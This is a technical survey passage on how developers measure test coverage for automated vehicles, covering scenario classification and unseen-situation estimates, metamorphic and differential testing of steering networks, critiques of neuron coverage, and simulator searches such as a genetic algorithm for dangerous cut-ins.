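A classification tree assigns each situation in a recorded drive to a class through a series of questions. Is the car on a motorway? If not, is it at a junction? If so, does the junction have traffic lights? Each path through the tree is one class, and coverage is the share of paths that appear in the recordings. Since later questions depend on earlier answers, the tree can leave out combinations that cannot occur, which a grid of all combinations would count as permanent gaps. De Gelder and colleagues give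 the related example of a vehicle cutting in on a single-lane road, which is so unlikely that 100% coverage may be neither achievable nor necessary.

Trees suit questions with a fixed set of answers, but the number of road users varies between scenes. Mühlenstädt and Bause therefore represent each moment in traffic as a graph. Every road user is a node, and the links show who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane and who is coming the other way. Their program ignores vehicles that are too far apart and drops links that other links already imply. It then searches each graph for 18 hand-written patterns of two to five road users, called archetypes. An archetype can match even when the scene contains other vehicles.

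They applied the method to 17,000 real scenes from Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities, and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. The archetypes covered 62% of the nodes across the two datasets. One pattern, in which a car leaves its lane in front of others at a junction, occurred in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulator, at 42.3% against 31.8%. Speeds within the same pattern could also differ between the datasets. In one pattern, the simulator had few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 m/s.

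Mühlenstädt and Bause also looked for patterns that rarely occur together in the simulator, and report that following and overtaking coincide in 15.2% of real scenes but 1.8% of simulated ones. This is the right kind of check for the pedestrian example, but the figures are hard to interpret because the pattern names in the comparison do not match their list of 18 archetypes. The graphs contain no weather or lighting unless an engineer adds them.

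In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automate the sorting of situations for a whole fleet. They took 90,000 clips of 5 to 15 seconds from the vehicles of Nuro, a self-driving company. They looked for 68 types of conflict, such as another vehicle turning across the car's path, taken from SHRP2, a large US study of human driving. A mostly automated annotation tool labelled 10,000 clips. The team used 8,000 of these to adapt a large vision-language model, which then labelled the remaining 80,000 clips. SCOUT is a much smaller network that learned to reproduce the large model's labels from features that the car's perception software had already computed.

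On the remaining 2,000 clips, SCOUT had a precision of 0.82 (the share of reported conflicts that were correct) and a recall of 0.79 (the share of actual conflicts that it found). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.80, against 0.84 for the large model. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per clip, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Yildiz and colleagues treat the reference labels as human-made, but most came from the automated tool, so the scores mainly measure agreement with that tool.

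The scores measure how accurate the labels are, not how much of the conflict list the fleet has encountered. For rare conflicts, a few wrong labels can distort measured coverage. If a conflict type occurs in none of the 90,000 clips but the network wrongly reports it in 0.1% of them, the developer will count 90 examples of a conflict the fleet has never encountered.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded

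A hand-written list cannot show how much of real traffic it leaves out. Statistics can provide an estimate, provided that the recordings are a fair sample. Suppose that a fleet records 10,000 situations and that 120 of them belong to classes seen only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next situation will belong to an unseen class as:

f₁ / n = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

Here f₁ is the number of classes seen once and n is the number of recorded situations. The estimate works because a situation that is the only one in its class would have been new if the other 9,999 had been recorded first. This is true of 120 of the 10,000 situations, so the next situation has about a 1.2% chance of being new. A car that meets 50 situations an hour will meet one from an unseen class about every 100 minutes.

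The number of missing classes must be estimated separately, much as ecologists estimate how many species they have yet to find. Chao's formula gives a lower limit of f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of classes seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If f₁ is 120 and f₂ is 40, the lower limit is 180 missing classes. Celin's thesis at the University of Padua similarly used estimators from biology to predict how many scenario classes an automated vehicle may have to handle.

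Good–Turing assumes that recorded and future situations are independent draws from the same distribution, so it cannot use recordings from one city in summer to estimate what is missing for another city in winter. Ten clips of the same roadworks are not independent. Counting them separately makes a class that the fleet has met once look as if it had occurred ten times, which lowers f₁ and makes the estimate too optimistic. Engineers also break the assumption when they add rare clips to a dataset, as in *AXE*.

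*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the method to classes with only a few examples, and splits a network's accuracy into a part for well-supported classes and a part for the rest. In the example, 1.2% of situations fall in unseen classes. If a network is right 99.9% of the time in seen classes and 50% of the time in unseen ones, 86% of its errors come from that 1.2%.

Pal and colleagues' data come from wearable movement sensors and hospital admissions, not vehicles, but they show how much the coverage estimate depends on the list of situations. In one movement dataset, they divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states, and the share of probability in poorly supported states rose although the 1,533 recordings stayed the same. With an even finer list, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. Successive recordings in that dataset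 overlapped by half, so they were not independent draws. A list with the single class "driving" gives an unseen share of zero, and a list so detailed that no situation repeats gives 100%.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues calculate how many situations a developer should record before stopping. They add a hypothetical undiscovered scenario type with probability p to the known types, then simulate random draws until every type has appeared. With 15 known motorway types and p = 0.001, a developer needs 2,991 situations for a 95% chance of seeing every type. This is about three divided by p, as in the rule for failure-free miles. For an invented city distribution, whose rarest known types had a probability of 0.0001, the requirement was 46,007. A developer who has recorded more than the required number without finding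 a new type can stop.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to highD, using a neural network to group similar scenarios. At p = 0.001, the rule required 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128 and 35,773 with 253. The training set of 9,841 scenarios would be large enough with 64 categories but not with 128. At p = 0.00001, the number of categories made little difference because the hypothetical type was so rare that it determined the required number of scenarios.

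These figures are rough. Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations, but their target precision required trillions. They had also balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common, which they are not in real traffic. Automatic grouping still requires choosing a list of features to describe each scenario, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* points out that the coverage of such grouping depends on whether those features are complete. The highD groups used only positions and speeds, so adding more groups would not have separated wet roads from dry ones.

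Even a common category may have too few examples to show how it varies. De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, measure this for single activities, such as braking. They describe each recorded example by d parameters and use n examples to estimate the probability distribution of those parameters. Their measure of incompleteness is the expected squared difference between the true distribution f and the estimate f̂:

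MISE(n) = E ∫ (f(x) − f̂(x; n))² dx

Because f is unknown, the error has to be approximated from the data. The estimate f̂ is a sum of small bell curves, one around each example. If the curves are too wide, they blur real differences, and if they are too narrow, the estimate depends too much on chance. With the best width, the error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(4 + d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of parameters. Halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data for one parameter and 4.8 times as much for five.

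The method does not show whether whole scenario classes are missing, a problem de Gelder and colleagues leave for later work. It is also insensitive to extremes. Very hard braking matters greatly for safety, but it is so rare that even a large relative error in its estimated probability adds almost nothing to the total error.

### What the vehicle did in the test

All these measures count the situations that testers present to the vehicle, not what the vehicle does in response. Hauer and colleagues describe a car on a two-lane motorway with a gap between two cars in the next lane. One version of the software moves into the gap and comes too close to another car, so the test reveals a fault. Another version keeps larger safety distances and stays in its lane. This version passes, but the test has not exercised its lane change, even though the coverage of inputs is the same for both versions.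 Hauer and colleagues conclude that developers need to generate new test cases for each version of the system.

Engineers can count behaviours, such as hard braking, completed and abandoned lane changes, and emergency stops, separately from situations. A drone's test suite might cover every combination of wind and obstacle, but if the drone always climbs over obstacles, the tests never check whether it can fly around one. Some measures combine situations and behaviours. PhysCov, which Yildiz and colleagues describe, uses both the vehicle's dynamics and its sensor inputs, so the same road scene can count differently at different speeds. Neuron coverage measures how many of the neural network's units the tests activate.

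### The long tail of rare events

Many developers follow ISO 21448, the SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality) standard, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, correct the system's response to each one and add the scenario to a catalogue. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

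In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, and Michael Wagner argue that the events that trigger failures may have a heavy-tailed distribution, with a large share of the risk spread over many very rare events. Finding enough of these events could then be too expensive, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

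Two hypothetical cars each meet a dangerous event once in 100,000 miles on average. Car A has ten unknown hazards, each occurring once in a million miles. Car B has 100,000 unknown hazards, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. After three million miles, car A's developer will have found about 95% of the hazards, and fixing them removes about 95% of the risk. Car B's developer will have found about 30 hazards, and fixing them removes 0.03% of the risk. In Littlewood and Strigini's software data, many faults each caused an error only once in thousands of years, which suggests that a car like B is plausible.

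One reply is that testers do not need to find every event, because many events belong to the same category. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) assume that every scenario in an ODD fits into at least one category, though this may require many categories. A fallen tree and an overturned lorry could both count as "obstacle across the lane", so a fix for one might also work for the other. This would make car B more like car A, but only if the car responds similarly to everything in the category. Hauer and colleagues use the example of a kangaroo to show that one new object can be enough to challenge a system.

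Developers can also share what they find. Op den Camp and de Gelder argue that covering an ODD, including its low-probability scenarios, requires collaboration, and they describe a common interface for searching separate scenario databases. If ten developers of cars like car B each drove three million miles and pooled their results, they would find about 300 hazards instead of 30, which is still only 0.3% of the total.

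Koopman and Wagner propose combining improvement during development with monitoring after release, and consider both essential. A fleet of cars like car B would meet about 1,000 of the hazards in 100 million miles of driving. Passengers and other road users would bear the risk in the meantime, so monitoring alone does not justify the release.

Developers can partly test whether the tail is heavy by counting how often hazards repeat. In three million miles, each car would have about 30 dangerous events if its developer made no fixes along the way. Car A's events would mostly be repeats, and the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next one is of a new type would be about 5%. Car B's events would nearly all be different, so the estimate would be close to 100%. The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts events into types, so two events should count as the same type if one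 fix would deal with both.

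## Experiments on the neural network alone

An end-to-end steering network is easy to test by itself because it takes an image and outputs a steering angle. Researchers have built such networks since at least 1989, when Dean Pomerleau described ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a vehicle from images of the road. Open-loop testing became much easier in 2016, when Nvidia published DAVE-2, which predicts the steering angle from one front camera, and Udacity, an online education company, ran a public competition for similar networks. Udacity released images from a camera behind a real car's windscreen, along with the human driver's steering angles. One version of the data has 101,396 images for training and 5,614 for testing.

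The usual score compares the network's angle θᵢ for each test image with the human's angle hᵢ:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ − θᵢ)²

This mean squared error can be very low even if the network fails badly on a few images, or on images slightly different from the recorded ones. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested three versions of DAVE-2 whose accuracy, measured as 1 − MSE, was above 99.9%. By making recorded images lighter or darker, it still found thousands of images on which one version steered differently from the others.

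### Comparing networks with each other

Nobody had labelled the altered images with the correct steering angle, so Pei and colleagues needed another way to check the output. They used differential testing, which gives the same input to several programs that do the same job. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong. Software engineers had already used this method to test compilers and PDF viewers.

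Their tool, DeepXplore, does not wait for a disagreement to turn up by chance. It starts with an image x on which all the networks agree, for example on "left", and picks one network, j, at random. It then looks for a change to the image that makes network j abandon that answer while the others keep it. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron n that no earlier test has activated. One formula combines these aims:

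objective = Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x) is the confidence of each of the other networks in the original answer, Fⱼ(x) is the confidence of the chosen network, and fₙ(x) is the output of the inactive neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the aims. If all three networks start with a confidence of 0.9 and λ₁ is 1, the first two terms total 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. If the chosen network's confidence then falls to 0.3 and the others do not change, the total rises to 1.5.

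DeepXplore uses gradient ascent to raise the objective. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective, moves the pixels a step in the direction that increases it, and repeats. Training a network uses similar calculations to adjust the weights, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Unrestricted changes could produce an image that no camera would, so Pei and colleagues allowed only certain changes, such as making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount, covering one small rectangle, or adding several black specks to imitate dirt on the lens. When the networks disagree, the search stops and the tool saves the image.

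The tool started each run with 2,000 randomly chosen images and changed only the lighting. It found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 disagreements for the three steering networks, and took about half a second on a laptop to find the first disagreement. In one example, a network steered left on the original image and right, towards a guard rail, on a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues describe this as a crash, but the network was processing still images, not driving a car.

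The search found failures close to many ordinary images, but like other searches for failures, it does not estimate how often the networks would fail in traffic. The tool also cannot find a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But their own three steering networks had similar designs and learned from the same Udacity data. If those data contained no snow, for instance, all three networks might misread a snowy road in the same way.

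They also retrained networks that read handwritten digits. They added 100 of the generated images to the training data, labelled by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percentage points more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. (An adversarial image has been altered, usually imperceptibly, to mislead a network.) They did not measure any such gain for the steering networks.

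### Adding rain and fog

A developer with only one network can test it by comparing its outputs on related inputs, which is called metamorphic testing. For example, a tester may not know the sine of some number, but does know that sin(−x) must equal −sin(x), so a program that breaks this rule has a fault. For a drone that looks straight down for a landing pad, rotating the image by 90° should rotate the pad's reported position by 90°. For a car, adding light rain to an image should leave the steering angle almost unchanged, because the road still bends the same way.

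Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built a tool called DeepTest around this last rule. It changes the brightness or contrast of recorded images, blurs, shifts, scales, shears or rotates them, and adds rain or fog with filters from Adobe Photoshop. Exact equality would be too strict a rule because several slightly different angles can be safe. Tian and colleagues therefore allowed an error of up to a chosen multiple, λ, of the network's usual squared error:

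(hᵢ − θᵢ′)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θᵢ′ is the network's angle on the altered image. The formula compares it with the human's angle rather than with the network's angle on the original image, so the tool needs labelled recordings. An error the network already made in clear weather can also contribute to a violation.

They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had finished second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition. Most of their figures use λ = 5, which is quite lenient. Chauffeur's reported MSE was 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25° of steering, so the tool reports an error only if the angle is wrong by more than √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55, or about 14°. Even so, it reported 6,339 errors:

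| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| One simple change, such as brightness or blur | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |
| Combined changes chosen to activate more neurons | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors themselves and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms in which the steering was safe. They call this check subjective and approximate. The totals also depend on the tolerance. With λ = 1 the tool reported 6,133 errors in rain, and with λ = 10 only 63.

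Rotating an image by 30° may change the correct steering angle. To avoid false alarms in such cases, the tool also discards any type of simple change that moves the network's overall MSE by more than 0.03. But this rule can discard real faults too. If a network steers badly on nearly all darkened images, its MSE rises sharply and the tool drops darkening from the count.

Retraining helped Epoch, the only one of the three networks on which it was tested. Rain and fog were added to recorded images, and a random 66% of the altered images were added to the training data, with the rest kept for testing. The mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog, from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain and from 0.10 to 0.09 on the original images, so retraining did not make clear-weather steering worse on average. But the training and test images came from the same recording, where neighbouring frames look nearly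 alike, and had rain and fog added by the same filters. The improvement may be smaller on another road in real rain.

### Generated snow and its successors

*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) objected that DeepTest's weather looked artificial. Its rain was a set of lines drawn over a dry scene, and its fog looked like smoke mixed into a darkened photograph. If a network fails on such an image, the fault may lie in the image rather than the network. Filters also cannot produce convincing snow, because snow changes the road and the trees in different ways.

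Zhang and colleagues instead used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to make images against a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their version also has encoders that compress a sunny image and a snowy image of the same scene into the same short list of numbers. To add snow, the software encodes a sunny image and decodes it with the snow generator. This method does not need photographs of the same place in both conditions, which are hard to collect. They took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos, and sunny scenes from Udacity.

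They then compared each network's angle on the sunny image with its angle on the generated one, and counted differences larger than a chosen limit:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above Rwightman in the competition, so a good score in sunshine did not predict stable steering in generated snow. Zhang and colleagues did not report checking for false alarms, and did not retrain any network.

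In rain, all 5,279 of Autumn's differences larger than 10° were also larger than 40°, which suggests one complete breakdown rather than thousands of separate faults. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Autumn fails because it has no memory of earlier images. Another possible cause is that Autumn works from optical flow, the apparent movement between frames. If software adds rain to each frame separately, the streaks and blurring can change between frames in ways that look like movement. Rambo, which had most of the errors in DeepTest's fog, also works from differences between successive frames. In both cases, the tests may have exposed a flaw in the altered images as well as one in the network.

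These experiments are now mainly of historical interest because image generators have become much better. By 2025, developers could generate whole videos instead of altering single frames. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025) produces matching views from several cameras and lets the user set the weather, the time of day and the movements of other vehicles. Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer1 (2025) can restyle a scene while following a depth map or an outline of its objects. Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026, generates lidar data as well as camera images. Such methods reduce the flicker that may have caused errors in Autumn and Rambo, and make it easier to keep the road in the same place when the weather changes.

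The metamorphic rule still holds only if the generator preserves everything that matters for steering. If the generator moves a lane marking by half a metre, the correct steering angle changes, and a realistic image makes this mistake harder to notice. Engineers can check for it by comparing the positions of the lane markings in the original and generated images.

### Neuron coverage and its variants

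DeepXplore and DeepTest both try to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. Ten random images were enough for full code coverage of the three steering networks, but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of their neurons. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed neuron coverage as a substitute, where T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons and t is a threshold:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / |N|

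A toy network with four neurons shows how this works. Its inputs, a and b, are the brightness of the left and right halves of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three test images have (a, b) values of (0.8, 0.5), (0.4, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.2).

| Neuron | Output | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | max(0, a − b) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | max(0, b − a) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
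| 4 | max(0, 1 − a − b) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

With a threshold of 0, the first image activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 2/4 = 50%. The second image adds neuron 2, which raises coverage to 75%, and the third adds neuron 4, which raises it to 100%. With a threshold of 0.5, only neuron 4 counts as active, so coverage of the same three images is 25%. Coverage does not measure whether the network steers correctly on any of them.

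K-multisection coverage is stricter. Engineers record the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data, divide that range into k equal sections, and count how many sections the tests reach:

k-multisection coverage = (number of sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

If each of the toy network's four neurons ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 5, there are 20 sections. The three images reach two sections of each neuron, so coverage is 8/20 = 40%. The method is one of a set of criteria called DeepGauge. Another, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs outside the range seen in training. A third, top-k neuron coverage, counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer at least once.

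Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test input is compared with the training data. Let A(x) be the list of neuron outputs that input x produces. One version estimates how densely the training examples x₁ … xₘ are packed around A(x), using a bell-shaped function K that is largest at zero:

surprise(x) = −log[(1/m) × Σ K(A(x) − A(xᵢ))]

The surprise is greater when fewer training examples lie near A(x). The other version is for networks that classify inputs. It divides the distance from A(x) to the nearest training example of the predicted class by the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class. If these distances are 0.6 and 0.3, the surprise is 2, and the input is further from its predicted class than that class is from the other. To turn either version into a coverage measure, engineers divide the range of surprise values into intervals and count how many the tests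 reach.

### Whether coverage predicts faults

Pei and colleagues support neuron coverage mostly with experiments on digit recognition. In one of their networks, each image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had on average 74 active neurons in common, compared with 46 for two images of different digits, so neuron coverage reflects real differences between inputs. When they included the coverage term in the search, the generated images differed more from the originals, but the search found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in the first of three trials). They consider this worthwhile because many disagreements may have the same underlying cause.

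The evidence is weaker for steering networks. Tian and colleagues found a strong correlation between neuron coverage and steering angle in Epoch (0.78), but almost none in Chauffeur (−0.10) or Rambo (−0.11). They reported all three as statistically significant, but with enough images even a tiny correlation can be significant. High coverage also does not rule out errors. One of Rambo's three component networks reached 97% coverage on 100 unaltered images, so a tester could have added almost no further coverage, yet Rambo made thousands of errors in artificial fog.

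Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods for making adversarial images, and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours. Their main measure of quality, the CLEVER score, estimates how much an image must be altered to change the network's answer. Its correlation with neuron coverage was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. The tests that raised coverage most also did not lead to the largest gains in robustness after retraining.

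The first result is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems. For each dataset, Dong and colleagues used the same test images to measure every network's coverage. The correlation therefore shows whether networks with more active neurons are more robust, but a tester wants to know whether one set of images finds more faults than another in the same network. The retraining result is more relevant to developers, but it concerns deliberate attacks rather than rain or darkness.

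Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether increasing neuron coverage produces better tests. They added a term to existing attack methods that pushed the generated images towards higher coverage, and found that the images became worse tests. Higher coverage went with fewer detected defects, less natural images and a bias towards certain answers. These results bear directly on DeepXplore and DeepTest, which both use coverage to guide their searches.

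Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) studied how to test neural networks using ordinary images in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They first had to decide what counts as one fault, since a hundred misread images may have a single cause. They grouped misclassified images by their features and by the wrong answers the networks gave, and treated each group as one fault. To check the grouping, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in one group at a time. The retrained networks correctly classified an average of 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that group, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. Counting groups is therefore an imperfect measure of faults, but a better one than counting errors.

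They then drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each set's coverage with the number of faults it revealed. Across four network-dataset pairs, this gave 20 correlations for neuron coverage, of which only two were statistically significant, at 0.27 and 0.29. Some newer criteria correlated more strongly with faults, but not consistently. For one digit-recognition network, the correlation for neuron boundary coverage was −0.30 with sets of 100 images and +0.32 with sets of 200.

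Aghababaeyan and colleagues propose measuring the variety of the images instead, without looking inside the network under test. A separate, pretrained network describes each image by a list of features, and these lists form the rows of a matrix V. The geometric diversity of the set is:

G = det(V × Vᵀ)

This is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two nearly identical images add almost no volume. On the same four pairings, the correlations with faults ranged from 0.25 to 0.39, and at least 19 of the 20 were significant. These correlations are more consistent than those for coverage but still modest, so a developer who picked the most varied test set would often miss faults that another set would reveal.

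In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) tried to improve coverage rather than replace it. They argue that older criteria fail because they treat each neuron separately, although the neurons in a layer work together. Their criterion, NLC (neural coverage), is roughly the average absolute covariance over every pair of neurons in a layer. Covariance is large when two neurons' outputs rise and fall together across the test set. They report that NLC correlates significantly with the diversity of the tests and helps find more varied errors.

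Critics replied in a January 2026 review that NLC lacks two properties a coverage measure should have, namely that adding a test never lowers the score and that the order of the tests does not matter. The first problem can arise with any measure based on variance. If a neuron's output is 0 on one test and 1 on another, the variance is 0.25. A third test with an output of 0.5 lowers it to 0.17, although the tests have now exercised more of the neuron's range. Software can avoid this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the score may depend on the order of the tests. The critics also question how Yuan and colleagues decided which test sets should rank above others when they evaluated NLC.

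Most of this dispute concerns networks that classify small images, so it does not settle how well any criterion works for driving. The developer of a steering network could repeat Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment with its own recordings. Until somebody shows a stable correlation for driving networks, low neuron coverage may be a reason to look for missing kinds of image, but high coverage is not evidence that the network is safe.

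### From single images to a moving car

All these experiments leave out the car's movement. Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested steering networks with and without this movement. In the offline (open-loop) tests, they measured the error in the predicted steering angle on a fixed sequence of images. In the online (closed-loop) tests, the network steered a simulated car, and they measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane. They had also checked that prediction errors were similar on simulated and real images, so the difference between the two kinds of test did not simply come from using artificial images.

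Offline testing missed many of the lane violations that occurred in the online tests. In those cases, the prediction errors were small on the recorded images, but their effects accumulated once the network was steering. Large offline errors, however, always led to serious violations online.

A rough calculation shows how quickly small errors can add up. If a car travels at speed v with a wheelbase L, and its front wheels point in the wrong direction by a small constant angle δ (in radians), after t seconds it has moved sideways by about:

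d = v²δt² / (2L)

At 72 km/h (20 m/s), a constant steering error of 1° moves a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase about 1.3 m sideways in one second. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on each side, so it crosses the line after about 0.8 seconds. If the error instead switches between 1° left and 1° right every tenth of a second, the car moves only about 0.13 m sideways in the first second. Both sequences have the same mean squared error, so the usual open-loop score is the same for both.

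In reality the network may correct the drift, depending on how it responds to images taken from off-centre positions, which are rare in recordings of careful human driving. If its error grows as the car moves away from the centre, each correction comes too late or is too small. But a network that corrects well may recover from a single bad frame, so DeepTest's 6,339 errors would not mean 6,339 lane departures.

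Haq and colleagues also looked for situations in which offline results would be accurate enough to replace online tests, which take more resources to run, but found none. Large offline errors reliably led to failures, so developers can use offline tests to reject a poor network without running online tests, but a network with small offline errors still needs closed-loop testing.

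## Searching for failures in driving simulators

Closed-loop tests usually begin in a simulator, but when drives are simulated at random, nearly all the time goes to uneventful ones. Search methods use the result of each simulated drive to choose the next, so that testing moves towards situations where the driving software fails.

### The closed-loop test bench

A test bench consists of a simulator, the driving software, other road users and a test oracle. The simulator stores the position and speed of every object and computes what the car's sensors would measure. The driving software receives these data as it would in a real car and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. The simulator then advances the simulation by a fraction of a second, updating the position and speed of every object. This cycle repeats until the car crashes, reaches its destination or runs out of time. The oracle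 checks the drive for collisions, and often also for broken traffic rules or a car that gets stuck.

Engineers can leave out the simulated cameras and lidar and give the planner a list of objects with their exact positions. This saves computing time and keeps perception errors from affecting a test of planning, but the test cannot show whether the perception system would miss a pedestrian.

The other road users may follow a fixed script, a formula for following traffic or a trained policy. A scripted car does the same thing whatever the car under test does, so it may run into the back of a car that has braked sensibly. Road users that react avoid some of these crashes, but their designer has to choose how they react.

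### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until two cars in the same lane touch if neither changes speed. It equals the gap between them divided by the closing speed, and it is infinite if the rear car is not faster. The lowest TTC during a drive shows how close the cars came to a crash, which a pass-or-fail result does not.

Suppose the car in the cut-in example has an undiscovered fault. It starts braking only 2 s after the other car's drift becomes noticeable, and then brakes at a constant 6 m/s². For simplicity, assume the other car keeps its speed and counts as being in the lane from the moment its drift becomes noticeable. The faulty car is travelling at 50 km/h and the other at 30 km/h, so the closing speed is 5.56 m/s. With a gap of 25 m, the TTC starts at 4.5 s and falls by one second every second until the faulty car brakes, reaching a minimum of 2.5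 s. With a gap of 14 m, the minimum TTC is 0.3 s and the cars come within 32 cm of each other. The faulty car passes both tests, but the drop in minimum TTC from 2.5 s to 0.3 s suggests that an even shorter gap is worth trying.

Time to collision (TTC) suits cars in the same lane better than cars on crossing paths. For crossing paths, *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "conflict time", the time between two vehicles reaching the same place. If one car reaches a point in a junction 8.0 s into the drive and another reaches it at 9.2 s, the conflict time is 1.2 s.

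### An evolutionary search for a dangerous cut-in

An evolutionary search, also called a genetic algorithm, improves a population of scenarios over several generations. The table shows how one works in the cut-in example.

| Generation | Scenario | Speeds (car under test / other car) | Gap | Lowest TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, random | 50 / 45 km/h | 40 m | 26.8 s |
| 1 | B, random | 60 / 45 km/h | 30 m | 5.2 s |
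| 1 | C, random | 50 / 30 km/h | 25 m | 2.5 s |
| 1 | D, random | 55 / 40 km/h | 14 m | 1.4 s |
| 2 | E, speeds from C and gap from D | 50 / 30 km/h | 14 m | 0.3 s |
| 2 | F, speeds from D and gap from C | 55 / 40 km/h | 25 m | 4.0 s |
| 2 | G, D with a faster other car | 55 / 45 km/h | 14 m | 3.0 s |
| 3 | H, E with a shorter gap | 50 / 30 km/h | 11 m | Crash |
| 4 | I, H with a shorter gap | 50 / 30 km/h | 8 m | Crash |

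The program first draws a population of four random scenarios and simulates each one. It scores them with a fitness function, here the lowest TTC, where a lower value is better. Selection keeps C and D as parents. Crossover exchanges their gaps to make E and F, and mutation changes one value of D to make G. Most changes make a scenario less dangerous, as in F and G, and the program drops both. In the next generation, it mutates E by shortening the gap to 11 m. The car now covers the gap in 1.98 s and hits the other car just before its own brakes come on.

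H is a genuine failure because UNECE's modelled driver needs a gap of only 10.0 m to avoid a crash at this closing speed. With the 8 m gap in I, the modelled driver would have crashed too. A search for low TTC tends to find such unavoidable crashes because its fitness function does not favour 11 m over 8 m. Engineers can add an avoidability check that replays each crash with the modelled driver in place of the driving software, and discards the crash if that driver also hits the other car.

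Random sampling would have found this fault quickly. With a fixed sideways speed and no braking by the other car, the fine grid from the earlier example contains 1,334 combinations of speeds and gap. The car crashes in 260 of them, so a random search would need about five drives on average to find a crash. A guided search is more useful when a crash requires several events in the right order. If another car can go straight, move left or move right in each of 20 seconds, it has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of moves, even at a constant speed.

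### Fuzzing

Fuzzing originally meant feeding a program many random or slightly altered inputs and watching for malfunctions. In driving tests, the inputs are scenarios. Random fuzzing ignores earlier results, while guided fuzzing keeps promising scenarios and alters them further. Many guided fuzzers are therefore evolutionary searches.

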